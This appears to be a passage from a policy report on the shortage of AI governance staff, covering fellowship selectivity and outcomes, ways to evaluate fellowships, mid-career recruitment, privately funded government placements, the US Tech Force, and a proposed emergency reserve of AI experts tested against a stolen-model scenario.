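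But the 26,000 applications come from fewer than 26,000 people. Someone who fails to get a place in winter can try again in summer, and GovAI advertised three versions of its winter 2027 fellowship. People also apply to several organisations at once. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an unsuccessful application that took 22 hours to MATS, a large fellowship that mainly trains technical researchers. It recommends putting effort into the MATS form because most other fellowships ask similar questions, so applicants can mostly copy their answers. If ten programmes each received 3,000 applications and everyone applied to five of them, the 30,000 applications would come from 6,000 people.

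Not every applicant has the right skills. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* distinguishes near misses, for whom there was no room, from people who need more training, people who chose the wrong programme, and long shots. More places would mainly help the near misses, and it is unclear how many of GovAI's applicants are near misses. If 5% of the 13,000 were good enough, GovAI would have 650 suitable people for 65 places and could expand several times over. If only 1% were, it would have 130, and better introductory courses might do more good than extra places. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, staff invite roughly the top fifth of applicants to a first interview, so they rule out the rest from the written form.

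Acceptance rates also depend on which applicants a programme counts. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that in summer 2025 MATS accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage but about 7% of those who completed every stage. Comparing GovAI's 0.5% with another programme's 7% could therefore exaggerate the difference in how selective they are.

Having so many applications also makes it harder to select good candidates. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 forms would take one person about 27 weeks of full-time work. GovAI had four people on its talent team in 2025, and they also had to run the fellowship. An automated test of abstract reasoning saves time, but that skill is only a small part of what a policy adviser needs, and some good candidates probably fail the test.

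### Empty places

A May 2026 review of talent constraints identified roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and found that at least a few had accepted fewer people than they had room for, which is surprising in a field with so many applicants. The reviewer took this as a possible sign that programmes struggle to find enough applicants who meet the basic requirements. The evidence came from the reviewer's own research, which was still unpublished, so it is hard to know how common unfilled places are.

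Fellowships can reject thousands of people and still have empty places if most applicants are unsuitable. IAPS, for example, expects to take up to 45 fellows, depending on the quality of the applicants. Programmes may also reject suitable people because nobody is available to supervise their subject. Or selectors may set their standards too high. They cannot be very sure how high to set them, because even good selection methods predict later performance only moderately well.

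The reviewer's best guess was that governance fellowships produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year, but this counts some people more than once. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Calvin Duff, who had already completed a GovAI fellowship on how Chinese internet users discuss Western essays about advanced AI, so the two fellowships trained one person. Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and studied Cantonese and written Chinese for two years, a background that governments need.

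It is even harder to find out how many graduates employers want. The reviewer found almost no public information on governance organisations' hiring needs. The most detailed account dated from 2023 and was based on interviews with a few employers. All wanted people who could turn broad aims into specific proposals for a government or an AI company. Few candidates could both judge whether a policy was a good idea and work out who would have to do what to carry it out. Some employers also found that junior researchers knew too little about how officials make policy.

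Those interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before the AI Office existed and covered research organisations, think tanks and labs but no government employers. The late-2025 interviews did include some government bodies, and employers again complained that technically strong candidates did not understand how government works, though only a minority of those interviews concerned governance. If the complaint is typical, another three months of research at a think tank will not help these candidates much, but more time in or near government might.

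Fellowship providers could collect better data on the shortage fairly easily. Organisations across AI governance already ask GovAI to recommend candidates. Each year, GovAI could record how many posts they were trying to fill, how many suitable people it could suggest and which posts stayed empty. These records would show more about the shortage than another count of applications.

### Too few supervisors

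The 2025 interviews suggest that a shortage of supervisors holds newcomers back. Organisations with little time for supervision hire people who can already work alone and reject promising candidates who would need a year or two of help. Employers see a shortage of experts in a field that seems to these candidates to have too many applicants.

GovAI's job advertisement also says that many of the people the field needs most are experienced ones, including research supervisors and policy advisers. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research management jobs are hard to fill too, because they require management experience and some knowledge of AI safety research, and because people who want to work in the field usually prefer to do research themselves. Research managers don't have to be excellent researchers, though, so organisations can recruit project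 managers and executive coaches from other fields. These recruits can keep a study on schedule, but someone else still has to judge whether, for example, a test for dangerous biological knowledge is sound.

Fellowships can grow despite the shortage because they use little of each expert's time. At ERA, 33 fellows each get one hour of mentoring a week for ten weeks, which takes 330 hours of outside experts' time, or about two months' work for one person. An employer who hired the same 33 people would have to supervise them every day, perhaps for years. Fellowship places can therefore increase much faster than jobs in which newcomers can continue to learn.

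Better AI tools may further reduce the demand for junior staff. New researchers have traditionally learned by searching the literature, writing first drafts and doing simple programming, and AI can now do much of this work. Some employers interviewed in 2025 expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They also found that experienced engineers benefited more from AI tools, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. AI has improved considerably since then, so the change may come sooner than those employers expected.

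Policy work could change in a similar way. GovAI's annual report describes a randomised trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. If productivity doubled, one person could do the work of two. An employer might then hire fewer juniors or ask the same number to do more. The AI Office and AISI have far more work than their staff can do, so they seem more likely to ask the same number to do more. That is less certain at a think tank that already publishes as much as policymakers can read.

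The argument that AI will reduce demand for junior staff is convincing for routine research and coding, but weaker for investigations and diplomacy. Questioning a company's engineers, persuading another ministry and defending a decision in court are hard to hand over to a model. AI may also make newcomers easier to train, since they can ask a model basic questions instead of interrupting a supervisor.

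Even where AI can do junior work, employers who stop hiring junior staff will eventually run short of senior staff. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because someone it has spent three years training can leave for a lab that pays several times as much. Governments or donors therefore have a good reason to pay for training, but they would have to fund longer first jobs as well as three-month fellowships.

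### Where fellows go

A year after finishing, about 60% of GovAI's fellows have settled into a longer-term job in AI governance. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. At that rate, about 49 of the 81 fellows of 2025 would end up in longer-term governance jobs. If all governance fellowships together had 500 graduates a year and the same success rate, they would add about 300 people a year, or fewer if some graduates took two fellowships.

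The broadest public evidence comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, in which Christopher Clay examined the careers of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. About 80% were working in AI safety. Clay calls this a rough indication rather than a firm result. He found the fellows through LinkedIn, so the data leave out anyone who did not mention the fellowship there, and people who moved to unrelated careers may be less likely to mention it. He produced the figure quickly, with help from AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Some of the people were also still doing their fellowships.

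The dataset is a poor guide to governance careers because about a third of the people in it came from MATS. A GovAI fellow who became a technical safety researcher would count towards Clay's 80% but not GovAI's 60%. By Talos's own count, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety.

Fellowships do not always lead directly to a job. In Clay's data, 21.5% of people had done at least one other fellowship, and about 11% had done one afterwards. At ERA, 20% had done another fellowship afterwards. A second fellowship may be worthwhile for someone who is changing careers and needs six months instead of three. It may also mean that the person could not find a job.

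Most of those who stayed in the field worked for nonprofits. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of its more than 200 former fellows. It lists three at AISI, one at AISI's American counterpart, and most of the others at think tanks and other nonprofits. Alexander Davies, one of the three at AISI, is probably the Xander Davies who leads the institute's red team. A placement rate can't be calculated from this list because ERA chose the names to show what its alumni can achieve. The list does show that a short fellowship can come before an important government job.

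People who join nonprofits can still help governments, but a regulator cannot assign an investigation to a think tank researcher. More fellowships will not fill many government posts if their graduates find the pay too low or lack the required citizenship.

### What fellows would have done anyway

A placement rate shows how many fellows went on to work in the field, but not how many did so because of the fellowship. The fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what fellows do and what they would have done without it. Suppose 60% of a cohort of 65 work in AI governance a year later. The fellowship added six or seven people if half of the cohort would have done so anyway, but about 32 if only a tenth would have.

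Many fellows may well have entered the field without a fellowship, because selectors choose able people who already care about AI, and these people are the most likely to succeed without help. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without any pay. But enthusiastic people may still lack a supervisor or contacts. One former ERA fellow considers it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without the fellowship. ERA selected that quotation, and people often misjudge what would have happened to them otherwise, but some fellows who believe this are surely right.

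A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, which covered ERA and Talos but not GovAI or IAPS, found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two had published response rates for the surveys used to support their claims. Most of these programmes are small and have few staff to spare, but they keep the application scores that a comparison would need.

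A good study would follow applicants who scored just above and just below the admission line. Before seeing any results, the researchers would choose an outcome, such as full-time work in AI governance 18 months after the decision, and then compare the two groups, mostly using public career profiles. The groups should be similar at the start, because small differences in score mean little. For example, one senior researcher rated 60 junior colleagues and later rated them again. The two who did best had originally been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

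The main difficulty is the small number of fellows. If 18 of 30 applicants just above the admission cutoff went into AI governance, compared with 12 of 30 just below it, the difference would be 20 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 25 points either way, so the fellowship might have had no effect. With 120 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 12 points. A single programme would need several years to reach that number, but several programmes could reach it sooner by pooling their data. Programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications in research, and could ask future applicants for permission on the form.

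Drawing lots among borderline applicants would give stronger evidence. GovAI could admit its best 45 applicants as usual, then choose the last 20 at random from the next 60. Differences in ability or motivation between the borderline applicants who got a place and those who did not would then tend to even out. After six cohorts, or three years, the study would have 120 people who got a place and 240 who did not, enough to detect a difference of 20 points fairly reliably.

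Programme leaders may object that AI is advancing too quickly to give places to anyone but the strongest applicants. This is a good argument against choosing a whole cohort by lot, but a much weaker one against choosing the last 20 places that way, because selectors cannot reliably rank the people competing for them. Comparing applicants on either side of the usual cutoff instead would not change who gets in.

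Either study would mainly measure the effect on borderline applicants, who may need a fellowship more than the strongest ones do. Some of those who narrowly missed a place at GovAI would go to ERA or IAPS instead. The results would then show how much better GovAI is than those programmes, which is useful to a donor choosing between them. A government deciding whether to fund fellowships at all would need to know how people fared without any fellowship, so the researchers should record who attended another programme.

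They should also ask employers whom they would otherwise have hired. If a former fellow gets a job at a think tank and the runner-up was equally good, the fellowship has helped the fellow but added nobody to the field, unless the runner-up finds another job in the field. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty for a year, the fellowship has added a year of work.

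## Recruiting experienced people and placing them in government

Employers who need someone with ten years' experience of running investigations or managing engineers have to recruit people in mid-career, because a three-month fellowship cannot provide that experience. These people usually have a good job already and little spare time to learn a new field. Governments can also borrow experts for a year or two, or call them up for a few weeks in an emergency.

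### Changing career after 15 years

For a 2026 study of careers in AI safety, researchers interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had tried to enter the field and seven people who lead or recruit for its organisations. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years in areas such as law, technology and policy, said that trying to enter the field was the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change. Seven eventually felt they could not keep trying, and five focused on their own projects.

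The employers had plenty of applicants. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another usually found at least 20 people in each round who looked qualified straight away. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some applicants had met employers who would rather leave a job unfilled than hire the wrong person. Several recruiters asked which AI safety events and programmes candidates had attended, or checked whether they knew the field's vocabulary. A lawyer with 20 years' experience might fail that check and still be good at the job. But the employers have some reason for caution, because at one organisation people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

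The study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article by the same researchers, so people with frustrating experiences are probably over-represented. The researchers also did not separate those who had found a job from those still looking. The employers were mainly AI safety organisations, so the results are weak evidence of how the AI Office or AISI treats mid-career applicants.

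80,000 Hours reviews the senior roles that employers struggle to fill. These include chief operating officers, who build an organisation's systems for hiring, pay and management, and chiefs of staff, who take over part of an executive's work. Recruiting leads and programme managers are also scarce. In two surveys of AI safety organisations, employers said senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill. At least one nonprofit plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year, which would be difficult without more managers.

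Many experienced applicants fail early in hiring because they know too little about AI safety or the employer's priorities. Employers want this knowledge because, for example, a chief operating officer may have to plan a budget around a forecast of AI progress. But people outside the field have few chances to show this knowledge and judgement, and managers rarely have published work as evidence of it. Some organisations promote junior staff instead. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders.

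This is reasonable for a chief of staff who will speak for a director, but less so for someone who will run payroll or IT. 80,000 Hours says the bar is usually lower for such well-defined jobs. Employers may also underestimate how quickly a capable manager can learn. If a manager needs three months to learn the subject, and finding someone who already knows it takes eight, hiring the manager saves five months.

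Governments already employ many experienced managers and can move them into AI work. The European Commission did this when it chose a digital policy official to lead the AI Office's safety unit. Organisations outside government sometimes undervalue people with this experience. An American who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, heard from several people in AI safety that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound. This prejudice is odd in a field that wants to influence governments, and it wastes former officials' knowledge of how governments make decisions.

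### Borrowing experts with private money

A government agency that has no funded post can still bring in an expert if someone else pays the salary. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by IAPS, ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, explains how this works in the United States. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for two years, and then for up to two more. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays, and a foundation can fund the lender so that the agency pays nothing.

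The borrowed expert can lead a project but cannot supervise federal employees, and must generally follow the same ethics rules as they do. Companies cannot lend staff under this law, so an engineer at a frontier lab is not eligible. The paperwork usually takes three to six months.

Critics of US placement schemes such as Horizon and TechCongress object that the schemes give private funders influence over policy. Without giving anyone orders, a donor could change which advice an official hears by paying only for people who worry about extreme risks, or only for people who want faster development. Lending of staff by companies raises a similar concern, and Senator Chuck Grassley has launched a review of a programme that lets privately employed people serve in federal roles.

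There is still a good case for private funding. An agency without its own expert may have to rely on what AI companies tell it, and those companies have a more direct interest in the answer than most foundations do. The agency also supervises the borrowed expert and can ignore the expert's advice.

The severity of the problem depends on how many experts share a funder and what they work on. If an office has two permanent AI specialists and borrows four more paid for by one foundation, that foundation could remove two-thirds of the office's AI expertise by not renewing its grants. A single borrowed engineer who tests software in an office of 50 is much less of a worry.

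A few safeguards would answer most of the criticism. Agencies could publish who pays for each placement, where the person works and what the job involves. They could choose the people without the donor's involvement and keep them out of decisions that affect the donor or the lending organisation. Several donors could pool their money, so that no single donor could end a placement because it disliked the advice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest similar limits for experts on loan from companies, including shorter assignments, reports to Congress and a ban on writing rules. Public funding would be better still, but it requires the budget that the agency lacked to begin with.

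### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force avoids private funders because its recruits are government employees. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for two years. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), about 500 recruits had started work by 17 November 2026, half the goal of 1,000 for the first group. Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

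Tech Force recruitment was slow at first and then sped up. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April. By May the agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. About 60 were at work in June, and roughly 440 more started over the next five months. At that rate the Tech Force would reach 1,000 people around May 2027.

Tens of thousands of people had come forward in the scheme's first month, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the shortfall. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained that recruits take too long to start once the Tech Force has found them. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that the preference federal law gives to military veterans had made hiring difficult. The government temporarily put him on leave for writing it.

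Slow hiring affects other recruiters too. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project says about 11,000 technologists have told her organisation that they want to work in government. She suggests testing an agency by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months. Another nonprofit, NobleReach, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first group and 3,000 applicants two rounds later.

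Kupor's figure covers engineers across many agencies and does not show how many, if any, work on AI governance. The recruitment drives for particular departments seem to be mainly about the government's own technology. NASA has one, and the Pentagon has another called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Robles (2026) reports in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that Kupor plans more. Replacing an agency's old payroll system is useful to the public but does not help check an AI lab's safety claims.

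The National AI Talent Surge, an earlier federal scheme, had a broader purpose. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* lists regulatory and policy capacity among the surge's priorities, alongside using AI in public services. But recruits do not always stay. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them have since resigned or accepted an offer to leave.

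The Tech Force will have the same problem by design. If it reaches 1,000 people and all of them leave after two years, it will have to replace about 500 a year. A bill in the House would make it easier for its members to move into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). That would help agencies keep people they have already trained.

The scheme does little about the shortage of senior staff, because it is for people early in their careers. OPM also wants at least 33% of all recruits from outside government to be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). This is a sensible goal for an ageing workforce, but the new recruits will need senior staff to supervise them.

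### A reserve of experts for emergencies

A government may also need a specialist at very short notice, and for only three weeks. O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to build surge capacity, which means arranging in advance to bring outside specialists into government quickly in an emergency. They expect that within two to five years the United States could face a crisis in which AI plays a decisive part.

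They give several reasons why permanent hiring would not be enough. Hundreds of specialists at industry salaries would cost too much, and federal pay limits would probably rule out such salaries anyway. The people with the most current knowledge work at the frontier of the technology, mostly outside government, and might fall behind if they left that work. Nobody can predict which skills the next crisis will require. The government was also cutting its workforce when the report came out.

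The cost argument is strong. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year each, 200 permanent specialists would cost $70 million a year. An initial top-level security clearance costs a little over $5,000 per person, so clearing 200 reservists would cost about $1 million. Paying them for six days of exercises a year, at the top federal base salary of about $163,000, would add roughly $750,000 a year. The office that ran the reserve would add to this, but the total would still be a small fraction of $70 million.

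The reservists would be American citizens from AI companies, universities, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and federally funded research centres such as RAND, as well as independent researchers. An office in a federal agency would recruit them by skill, get their security clearances in advance and hold joint exercises, perhaps twice a year. Between emergencies they would keep their normal jobs. During a call-up the government would pay them, and the law would protect their jobs as it does those of military reservists.

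Deciding which agency should run the reserve is harder. The White House has prestige but little experience of running operations, and its priorities change with each president. The Department of Homeland Security knows how to handle emergencies, but several researchers at frontier labs said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored. NIST has the most relevant knowledge, through its AI testing centre, but the centre is small and already has too much to do.

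### Legal authority, clearance and conflicts

Three existing laws or rules could bring the experts in, and each has a serious drawback for emergencies.

| Legal route | Who is eligible | Time to hire | Pay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3–6 months | Negotiable, and the lender can pay all of it | No one from companies |
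| Expert and consultant appointments | People from any employer | Possibly quick, but needs internal review | Up to about $163,000 a year, or none | Cannot do the work of an agency's regular staff |
| Schedule A appointment for a critical need | People from any employer | Possibly days or a couple of weeks | Ordinary federal scale | No more than 60 days in any 12 months |

Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring, similar to the Class Approvals that AISI uses. O'Brien and colleagues would prefer Congress to create a new power for hiring AI specialists in a crisis, because only Congress can also relax the pay rules. If Congress did not act, OPM could add a new exception to Schedule A on its own, which would probably be faster.

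A quick appointment is of limited use if the person appointed lacks the security clearance to see the evidence. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Temporary clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so much that the holder can do little. Agencies also have different rules on past drug use, which could exclude some people from Silicon Valley. The proposal would avoid the delay by clearing reservists before an emergency, and it recommends more consistent rules on drug use.

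Conflicts of interest are harder to solve in advance. Lab employees often receive part of their pay in shares, and few would sell them for three weeks of government work. The proposal would therefore make reservists "special government employees", a legal category for people who work up to 130 days a year. They could keep their normal salary during a call-up. But without a waiver, a criminal law would still bar them from working on matters that directly affected their own finances or their employer's. Agencies could also keep them away from certain information and decisions.

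The Institute for Law & AI and its partners argue that companies would gain little influence through a reserve, since the work would be short and technical. This is probably true of tracing a fault in a power company's software, but the argument is less convincing for assessing how dangerous a particular model is, because the answer could cost its developer a great deal of money.

### Testing the plan on a stolen model

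One scenario in the proposal shows how the reserve might work. Hackers steal the weights of a frontier model that is good at biological design and post them online. Officials need to know quickly how much the model would help someone make a weapon. A week is a realistic deadline, since the American and British institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 seven days after its release.

Officials would probably start with the American testing centre, but it had only slightly over 20 staff when the proposal was written, or three or four for each of its six current teams, and it had no vacancies in autumn 2026. Without a reserve, officials would look for outside help and find few ways to get it. An agreement to borrow someone from METR could take months. The centre could not easily appoint a consultant to evaluate models, because its regular staff already do that. A Schedule A appointment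 might take only a week or two, but the expert would still need a clearance to see any secret intelligence about who had downloaded the model.

With a reserve, cleared experts could start within a day or two, but some members would be unavailable. Suppose the reserve has 40 people who can test a model for biological risks. Ten work for the company that built the model, so conflict-of-interest rules exclude them. Another ten hold shares in its competitors and need waivers that do not arrive in time. If employers refuse to release seven of the remaining 20, the government gets 13.

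That is still a large team for this field, since Apollo used six people for its four-month study at OpenAI. But the rules exclude the people who know the stolen model best. The government could separately ask the company for information and use the independent experts to check it. The reserve therefore needs many academics and nonprofit staff, even though most of the expertise is in companies.

Employers may also refuse to release more than a few people. A lab that fears being the next target will want to keep its own security staff. METR has few staff to spare, and AI companies and other governments might need them in the same emergency. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the lending employer end an assignment at any time, so a reserve would need firmer agreements.

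The reserve's citizenship requirement would shrink the pool further. Non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, and those who have not since become citizens would be ineligible.

Thirteen experts could do useful work in a week only if someone had already prepared the tests, computers and secure rooms. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and a sound test of biological risks could take just as long. Permanent staff would have to build such tests in advance, update them as models improved, judge the reservists' findings, and advise ministers or agency heads on what to do.

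The reserve would help less if the dangerous model were still inside a company, because thirteen cleared experts could not test a model that its developer refused to hand over.

### Which constraints each route relieves

The four routes relieve different constraints.

| Route | What it can relieve | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-career recruitment | Too few senior staff | Low pay, too few funded posts |
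| Privately funded placements | Too few funded posts, and low pay if the donor pays more | Dependence on temporary money |
| Tech Force | Slow hiring, in part | Too few senior staff |
| Emergency reserve | Too few specialists and slow hiring, for a few weeks at a time | Everyday work such as investigations and building tests |

Mid-career recruitment is the only one of the four approaches that could provide permanent supervisors. An employer can begin by changing its own selection process. For example, a regulator could stop asking applicants about AI safety events, hire an experienced investigator and teach the technical background on the job. It could not train a research-grade evaluator this way, because those skills take much longer to learn.

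Private money can help an agency through a year without a budget, but it could worsen the underlying problem if lawmakers concluded that the agency could manage without public funds. An agency should therefore use borrowed experts partly to train its own staff, and ask for permanent posts before the grants run out.

None of these routes can fix a weak or unstable mandate. A senior recruit to the American testing centre would know that Collin Burns lasted less than a week as its director, and only an administration that wanted reservists' assessment could call them up. A reserve created by Congress would be harder to abolish, though, than one created by OPM, which a later administration could close without a vote.
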